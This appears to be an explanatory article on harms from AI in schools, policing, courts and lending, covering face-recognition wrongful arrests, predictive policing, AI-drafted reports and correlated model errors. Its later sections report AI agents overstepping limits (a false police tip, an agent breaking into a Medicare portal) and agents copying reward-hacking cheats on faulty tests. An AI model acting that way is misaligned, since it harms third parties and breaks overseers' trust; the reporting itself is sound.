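The inspector general saw no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race. This reasoning is weak because the biased hospital software did not use race either. A better test would compare false alarms for Black and white pupils carrying similar objects. Allen's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which testing the software could not show.

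Real guns are very rare among the objects that the software flags. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, that would leave 400 alerts, fewer than four of which required police. Some of the other alerts were still useful because they involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But nearly all the time that staff spend on alerts will go to ones that don't require police.

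The software can also miss guns. A pupil hurt in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol. Lowering the detection threshold would produce more alerts like the one at Kenwood and would still miss guns hidden from the camera, such as those inside bags.

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their complaint alleges that the schools had "no standards or protocols" to protect pupils from false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They want damages and a court order to stop the schools using gun detection until there are proper procedures and training. Their lawyers recommend that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status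 before they send anyone (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert*). That check could have stopped the call at Kenwood, which came 11 minutes after the district had cancelled the alert.

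## What has gone wrong in law enforcement?

Police guidance usually treats AI output as a lead for officers to investigate. The worst documented failures are arrests of innocent people after officers instead treated a face recognition match as an identification. Software that predicts where crime will happen, or how a defendant will behave, has affected far more people, but it is harder to say whom it harmed. Police have also begun to use text written by language models, and some of that text has been false.

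### How a face search works

Police run a retrospective search when they want to identify someone after a crime:

1. An officer submits a probe image, a picture of the unknown person from, say, a shop's camera.
2. The software compares that face with every face in a database, such as photographs of people whom police have arrested, and gives each comparison a similarity score.
3. If the police have set a threshold, the software drops every face that scores below it.
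4. It returns the rest as a candidate list, with the most similar face at the top.
5. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and chooses one or none. An investigating officer then decides what to do.

In a live search, cameras compare people in a street with a watchlist of wanted people. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live searches, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST.

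Even a very accurate face recognition system makes mistakes when the database is large. If it matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of one million faces will match about ten innocent people. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he will be one of about 11 candidates; otherwise, all the candidates will be innocent.

Checking the list by eye is hard because the ten innocent people on it are the ones, out of a million, that the software rated most similar to the suspect. A strong resemblance therefore proves little, and an officer needs evidence that does not depend on the face, such as phone records or an alibi.

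### An arrest in Southampton

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that Thames Valley Police had run footage of the burglar through the UK's Police National Database, and the facial recognition software had suggested Choudhury. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police released him without charge that time but kept the photograph.

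The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on this software says that two people must compare the images and that investigators must always look for other evidence before they act. Choudhury's case shows how little protection those rules gave him:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Compare the images by eye | The force says its investigating officers judged that Choudhury matched the footage. He says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. |
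| Find other evidence before acting | The force's public explanation mentions none. |
| Consider an alibi | Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Officers took him into custody anyway. |
| Compare the man himself with the footage | This happened only at the interview, hours later. He says the officers told him they already knew he was not the suspect. |

Police released Choudhury at 2 a.m. after almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but the officer who wrote to him saw no need to raise the matter as a lesson for the organisation. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection and equality law, among other grounds, according to Doughty Street Chambers'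 *Automated facial recognition software*. He now has a second custody photograph and fears that it will lead to more arrests.

### Other wrongful arrests

In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people arrested, counted 15 known US cases of wrongful arrest involving face recognition in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine by March in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Both figures are minimums, since a suspect may never learn that software picked them out. A later case, described below, comes from Kentucky, which is not on the ACLU's list. Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

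By November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that around that time, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had arrested even though 31 faces ranked above his on the candidate list.

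In several US cases, police did have a second piece of evidence, but it depended on the first. Software suggested Robert Dillon as the man who had tried to lure a child at a Florida restaurant, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, and an employee then picked his photograph from a line-up. The software had chosen him because he resembled the suspect, so a witness comparing him with a few random strangers was quite likely to choose him too. The ACLU says that police did not tell the court that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, or that number-plate readers had no record of Dillon's car nearby.

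A police force neighbouring Fargo, North Dakota, ran a facial recognition search with photographs from fake identity cards and got a match to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother. For a second piece of evidence, a Fargo detective compared video of a bank fraudster by eye with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, and she became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Lipps, who says she had never been to Fargo, spent more than five months in custody. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that Fargo's police chief first defended his department's safeguards and admitted mistakes a week later. Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million, according to A&E.

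Police arrested Kimberlee Williams for crimes committed in Maryland while she was in Oklahoma. On her behalf, the ACLU has asked three Maryland police departments to ban arrests based only on a face recognition match and a later identification by a person (ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*). Such a ban would probably have prevented Dillon's arrest, and perhaps Choudhury's.

A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police jailed for cheque fraud although he had not been at the bank. The complaint says the detective's department forbade officers to treat a face recognition match as proof of identity. The ruling lets the case proceed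 but does not decide whether the detective is liable.

### Error rates by race

The software that suggested Choudhury produces more false matches for Asian and Black people than for White people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs. The laboratory ran some searches with the volunteer's own picture in the database and others without it:

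| Threshold | Found the right person | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A false match here means that a search for someone who was not in the database returned at least one face above the threshold. The table does not show what share of candidates or arrests are wrong. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for White people is so low and uncertain that the exact ratio between groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

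False matches harm people in the database who look like the suspect, usually people from the same demographic group. The laboratory also estimated who would be falsely matched if the people police searched for had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black and Asian people would make up more than half of the false top candidates, although they were under a fifth of those arrested. The real share is probably lower, because the test database held equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces.

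In other ways the test was easier than police work. Its photographs were mostly clear, and it used about one hundredth as many images as the national database, which holds about 19 million. At the same threshold, a database 100 times larger produces about 100 times as many false matches.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced it. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads, Wilding and Boffey report. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven percentage points of correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But blurred images score lower even when the match is correct, so the police probably lost some real suspects too.

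The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. The *Summary* suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower, since it says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower did that in the laboratory's results. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in the week before the Home Office published the test, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

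The Home Office has bought replacement software that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and Biometric Update reports very small differences for the top-ranked algorithms in the latest US government tests. Better software should reduce the racial gap in false matches, but it will not stop an officer from arresting the wrong person based on a resemblance.

### The police's case for face recognition

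Police argue that face recognition finds suspects they would otherwise miss. After the national database received a new algorithm in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches. London's Metropolitan Police credits fixed cameras in part of Croydon with a 12% fall in some crimes, and says an arrest by traditional methods takes 53.9% more officer time than one using face recognition. Wilding found weaknesses in both of the Metropolitan Police's claims. Crime rose in one of the areas right beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards, and the comparison of arrests leaves out the cost of the technology and the seriousness of the offences.

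Live facial recognition cameras can lead to few arrests. Thames Valley Police scanned about 100,000 faces in its first months of using them and made six arrests. The national standard allows fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, so a system that only just met it could produce almost 100 false alerts in a crowd of that size. Good systems produce far fewer. In a laboratory test, the software that Essex Police uses stayed well below the limit and showed no significant bias at three different thresholds, according to Essex Police (2026). The force had paused its cameras after an earlier study and waited for this result.

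The police chiefs' council has also reissued its training, and the Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the national database. The data protection regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*), and retrospective searches led to the arrests described above.

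### Predicting where crime will happen

Some police forces use past crime records to choose where to patrol, but patrols also create records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and each of a force's ten patrols records ten offences a month wherever it goes. District A had six patrols last month and district B had four, so the records show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. If software assigns patrols in proportion to those records, A gets six again and the next month's records are the same. If it sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, A will show 100 offences next month and B none.

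Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that even a small real difference between two districts can eventually draw nearly all patrols to one of them. They proposed giving less weight to each offence police discover in places they visit more often. In the example, dividing each district's records by its share of the patrols gives 100 for both. Crimes that victims report weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on a patrol being there.

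The type of crime therefore matters a great deal. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the published method of PredPol, a US company, to drug offences in Oakland, California. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs about equally. PredPol replied that its product did not predict drug crime. The product mostly predicted burglary and car theft, which victims tend to report.

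Evaluations of the software in use disagree:

- In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) compared PredPol's method with the maps of human analysts. Patrols that followed the software cut crime by an average of 7.4%, and those that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded the company.
- In Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) found no significant fall in property crime. Some police districts did not keep up the extra patrols, so the trial was partly a test of management.
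- In Plainfield, New Jersey, The Markup checked 23,631 predictions from 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. Patrols could in principle have deterred the others, but a police captain said the force had hardly used the predictions.

Another study of the Los Angeles trial (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers used the software's predictions and days when they used the analysts'. This is evidence that the software did not worsen racial bias in arrests compared with the analysts. It cannot show that either set of predictions was fair, because both were based on the same police records. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget.

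### Risk scores in court

Stevenson found that releases rose slightly and briefly after Kentucky made judges consider risk scores. The rise helped White defendants more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in rural, mostly White counties changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Once she accounted for these regional trends, the scores had no effect on the racial gap in detention.

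Judges can also treat defendants with the same score differently. Kentucky's rules recommended release without a cash payment for people at low or moderate risk, but a judge could override the recommendation. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode it more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar White defendants. A fairer score, the issue in the COMPAS dispute, would not have closed this gap, because it came from how judges used the score.

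New Jersey made a much bigger change in 2017, when it introduced a risk score and almost abolished cash bail. The number of people in jail awaiting trial at the end of 2018 was about 44% lower than three years before. The score cannot explain all of the fall, because much of it came before the score was in use and the end of cash bail would have released many people anyway. According to the state's judiciary, Black people made up about 54% of the jail population both before and after the reform, although thousands fewer of them were in jail.

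Risk scores have had more influence over sentencing in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. The judges may have done this because they considered youth a reason for mercy, not simply because they misjudged the risk.

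### Police reports that AI drafts

A police report can determine whether prosecutors bring a charge, and an officer may rely on it in court a year later. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it.

The software is marketed mainly as a way to save time. Axon has publicised one police department's estimate that it cut writing time by 82%. In a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues (2024) found no significant time saving across 755 reports. Their paper, *No Man's Hand*, covers one department and an early version of the product, so other forces may save more time. Still, checking a draft properly takes up some of the time the software saves.

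Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are absurd and easy to notice. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, were more worried about plausible mistakes, and in 2024 they told police not to send them AI-drafted reports. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. An officer who signs such a report can be accused of lying, and a defence lawyer can use the mistake to attack the rest of the officer's evidence.

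Draft One, Axon's AI software for writing police reports, did not keep its first draft after the officer finished the report. An Axon product manager said the company chose this design to avoid "disclosure headaches", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Without the draft, nobody can later tell which sentences came from the software and which from the officer's memory. If a report describes a suspect who "reached for his waistband" and the video does not show it, a court will want to know whether the officer or the software wrote those words. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version.

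### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police included false information from a general-purpose AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, in a report. On 16 October 2025, a safety group at Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the force's advice. In a document for the group's next meeting, the force cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that Copilot had made up.

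The invented match came too late to influence the original ban, but the case for the ban already included other AI output. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traces some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam in 2024 to a Copilot query. A senior officer included some information from an AI search in a letter of 10 October, when the group asked for a clearer reason to exclude the fans. Dutch police disputed much of the force's account.

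Senior officers then gave Parliament the wrong explanation twice. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the reference to West Ham came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. Evidence from the force suggested that somebody had used Copilot without permission and had not told Guildford at first. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "lack of professional curiosity".

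AI was only part of the problem. The police inspectorate found that confirmation bias had shaped the force's advice, and the committee agreed. Officers had destroyed their notes of the conversation with Dutch police. A claim that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Amsterdam was Guildford's own "professional assumption". Copilot supplied false details to people who were already inclined to believe them, and the council's safety group did not press for proof.

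The Home Secretary said in January that she had lost confidence in Guildford (Campaign Against Antisemitism, *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police*, 2026), and he stepped down under mounting pressure (Hello Rayo, *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*). The police watchdog is investigating how officers gathered and presented the information. West Midlands Police had told the safety group that Jewish groups had raised concerns, but it had not consulted local Jewish representatives before the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. It has apologised to Birmingham's Jewish community.

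## Why can an AI that errs less often than people do more harm?

An error rate measures how often mistakes happen, but not who suffers from them. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a more accurate model will wrongly refuse fewer people. But if every other bank buys the same model, the people it does refuse can't get a loan from any bank. Some AI mistakes are also harder to notice than a person's, and an AI agent can do damage that no clerk would have done.

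### Five lenders and one model

Suppose that 100,000 people who would all repay a loan apply to the same five lenders. Each lender's staff wrongly refuse 10% of them, and the mistakes are independent, so a refusal by one lender does not make a refusal by another more likely. The chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or one in 100,000. Then all five lenders adopt a single model that wrongly refuses only 5%:

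| Lenders that wrongly refuse the applicant | Applicants, separate staff | Applicants, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 95,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three or four | 855 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 5,000 |
| **Total wrong refusals** | **50,000** | **25,000** |

The model halves the number of wrong refusals, and about 36,000 more people receive none. But 5,000 people now cannot borrow from any lender, compared with one before. A person refused by one lender spends an afternoon applying to another, but a person refused by all five may lose the house. This is correlated error, in which several institutions make the same mistake about the same person because they use the same or similar models. In financial markets, using the same or similar models can make firms sell at the same time.

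Real lenders were not fully independent, because they read the same credit reports. Suppose errors in those reports made every lender refuse the same 2% of sound applicants. About 2,000 people would have been shut out before lenders used AI. The shared model would raise that number to 5,000, but a shared model with an error rate of 1% would cut it to 1,000. To judge the risk, a regulator would need to know both how accurate the new model is and how much the lenders' old mistakes overlapped.

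### When a more accurate ranking leads to worse choices

Correlated error can also hurt the institutions themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each hire one candidate, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. If both use the algorithm, the employer who hires second usually has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

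The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in each must be better, on average, than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, an employer who hires second must do better when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate people are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers would choose to use, although both would do better on average if neither used it.

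The same logic applies to two universities that each award one scholarship. In this invented example, three applicants have qualities of 10, 5 and 0. A university's own panel ranks them correctly half the time and at random otherwise, and the shared software ranks them correctly 53% of the time:

| Who uses the software | Average quality, university A | Average quality, university B |
|---|---|---|
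| Neither | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| Only A | 6.47 | 6.31 |
| Both | 6.33 | 6.33 |

Each university gains by switching to the software, whatever the other does, but if both switch, both end up very slightly worse off than before. The loss disappears once the software is right more than about 54% of the time. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates the most that a certain kind of hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of the problem. Overall welfare is also a total, so it can rise while the same few people lose every time.

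### Do different models make different mistakes?

Institutions could try to avoid correlated errors by buying from different developers, but tests suggest that this helps less than they might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models' answers to exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions.

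| Test | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | How often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer | 60% | 33% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | The same, mostly with ten options per question | 42% | 13% at random |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 568 questions | Correlation between two models' errors | 0.77 | About 0.1 to 0.3 between people |
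| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | How often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer | 87% | None given |

Pairs of models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies, so the remaining errors may overlap more as models improve. Part of the overlap comes from the questions, because some have a tempting wrong answer that would tempt people too. Only the forecasting test has a human comparison, which comes from earlier research.

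Shared mistakes also limit what an institution can gain by asking several models and taking a vote. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

The newest results come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who asked pairs of models to judge the same factual claims. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is:

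*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two lenders with different models might each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants. Of 100,000 sound applicants, 250 would be refused by both lenders if the models' errors were independent, and 5,000 if the errors were identical. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, the number would be about 1,440. Nobody has published that correlation for real loan decisions, so the last figure only illustrates the possible size of the problem.

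Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. On a measure based on the models' internal activity, choosing two from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On a second measure, that share rose slightly. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test paired true claims with false ones, so this figure would be lower in records that contain few errors. Even so, a hospital that uses a second AI to check the first should not treat their agreement as confirmation.

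Kim and colleagues also simulated how overlap affects applicants. They had 20 models rank 60 real CVs, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers using a mixture of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. The title of *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes this kind of exclusion, although some of these applicants may have been unsuitable.

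In a second simulation, where each employer had one job to fill, sharing a model had some benefits. People the model ranked highly got several offers and could take the job they liked best. Applicants who could apply to 30 employers were about seven times as likely to be hired as those who could apply to only one when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all employers used the same model. The shared model therefore reduced the advantage of having time to send many applications. These benefits depend on there being a fixed number of places, as at a university. When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the loan does not necessarily go to someone else.

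### Is one shared model easier to fix?

Defenders of shared models can reply that one model is easier to inspect than the judgement of thousands of employees. An auditor can test it once, and one correction reaches every customer. The maker of the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs found a way to remove most of the measured bias. In the lending example, a correction that halved the model's errors would mean 2,500 fewer people were refused by all five lenders.

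This argument is strong when someone knows about the fault. But a shared model removes one way of finding it. When four lenders accept an applicant and a fifth refuses, the fifth has a reason to look again. When all five refuse, each decision seems to support the others, and none of the lenders learns whether the applicant would have repaid. They could learn by lending to a small random sample of the people the model narrowly refuses and recording how many repay.

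For factual questions, Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for shared errors that needs no answer key. For example, a tester could ask two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. If both answer that 61 is larger and not smaller, they also share an error, but the check misses it because their answers are consistent. The check can therefore reveal some shared errors but cannot rule out others.

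### Fluent answers without knowledge

A made-up fact can enter a file unnoticed, whereas a refused applicant at least knows about the refusal. Copilot invented a football match that got into a West Midlands Police document because it looked like any other fixture. A junior doctor who is unsure about a dose will often hesitate or look it up, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it lacks the information.

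Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests how often this happens. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which include health, law and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, dropped questions that had become too easy. A model may decline to answer. Of all the questions that it does not get right, the share that it answers wrongly is what the firm calls its hallucination rate:

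| Model and setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The first three figures come from the firm's reports *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the last two from its results page.

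The 59% is a hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model either got wrong or declined, not as a share of all its answers. Suppose that one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines eight. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model answers ten correctly and nine wrongly, and declines 81. Its hallucination rate is nine out of 90, or 10%, but 47% of the answers it gives are wrong.

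The real results are similar. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or more than half of those it did not get right. That share, called the hallucination rate, was only 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Models' knowledge has improved quickly since Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, when all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

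The test measures what a model can recall without help, not how well it interprets a patient's record or how often it errs when it can search a hospital's drug database. Search should help, though a model that misinterprets a term may search for the wrong thing. The rates also don't show how much harm a wrong answer does, or whether its wording would have warned a reader that it might be wrong.

For high-stakes decisions, an AI that declines to answer more often may be safer even if it gets fewer cases right, because staff can handle the cases it declines. An AI that answers every case saves staff more time, but they have to work out which answers are guesses.

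### Actions that nobody asked for

An agent can also do damage by taking a step outside its task. Suppose a records clerk makes 20 small mistakes in 1,000 tasks. An agent makes only five in the same number of tasks, but one of the five is sending a patient's test results to her employer. The agent's error rate is a quarter of the clerk's, yet that one disclosure could do more harm than all 20 of the clerk's mistakes.

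On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. Police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

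Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction on data. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training and has cut off live web access during internal evaluations.

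On 19 June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government says the agent accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

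*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes delays in reporting the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency first read the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

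### Cheating that spreads between agents

Institutions increasingly use agents in teams that share files and notes, so other agents can copy one agent's bad shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade any trick to pass that test and told the agent to report a task it could not complete.

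Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared file. Rejecting cheats was a weak defence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the teammate's code also shows agents how to cheat.

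In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat most may depend on the task. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on the next problem. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

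### What this means for a supervised hospital or bank

These cases do not show how often a supervised agent in a hospital or bank would misbehave. OpenAI's agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Anthropic had let Claude act freely on random web pages, which no bank would do. OpenAI's search through billions of runs suggests serious breaches are rare, although a search of that size can miss some.

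A hospital can also make many such actions impossible. An agent without web access can't submit a false tip, and one with read-only access to a patient's file can't delete an allergy from it. These limits are more reliable than instructions, since many of Vaid's agents did not follow clear instructions. Requiring an employee to approve each irreversible action adds some protection, though human review has limits.

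The obstacles that led to these actions exist in ordinary workplaces. Suppose an insurer's software rejects any claim with an empty field, and an agent cannot find the date of an injury. It could ask a person or enter a plausible date. If the claim with a made-up date goes through, other agents that learn from past files may do the same. Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that passes tests the agents cannot see. The insurer could check a sample of dates against medical records before it lets agents use those files as examples.

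Institutions affected by an AI's error can also take months to learn of it. Philadelphia's police heard about the false tip after 81 days, and Australia's government received the first email after 83. Both AI companies have far more expertise in monitoring agents than a typical hospital, where a false entry in a medical record could affect several treatments over a similar period.

### Changes after approval

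A trial tests one version of a system on one group of people, and both can change once the system is in use. A supplier may update the model, shorten its instructions to save money or change its effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so even a change that sounds like an improvement can increase one kind of error.

Customers may not be able to see such changes. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit how well Claude Fable 5 helped with some work on developing AI models, and that users would not see when this happened. It soon apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff". The software developer Willison (2026) quotes both statements in a blog post. The limits were part of the model's launch and did not concern medicine or lending, but they show that a supplier can make a model less helpful for certain requests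 without any visible sign.

A bank can catch many changes by saving a few thousand old applications and running them through the model again after every update. It should compare the decisions one by one, because averages can hide a change. If an update corrects 50 wrong refusals and adds 50 new ones, the error rate stays the same, but the bank wrongly refuses 50 different people.

A bank that tests a model only on old applications can't detect a change in who applies. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of sound applicants with salaries and 12% of those who are self-employed. If 10% of sound applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 3%. The bank then launches an app that attracts many delivery drivers, which raises the self-employed share to 40%. The error rate doubles to 6%, although the model hasn't changed. To notice this, the bank needs recent cases, separate figures for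 each group and some way of learning which refusals were wrong.

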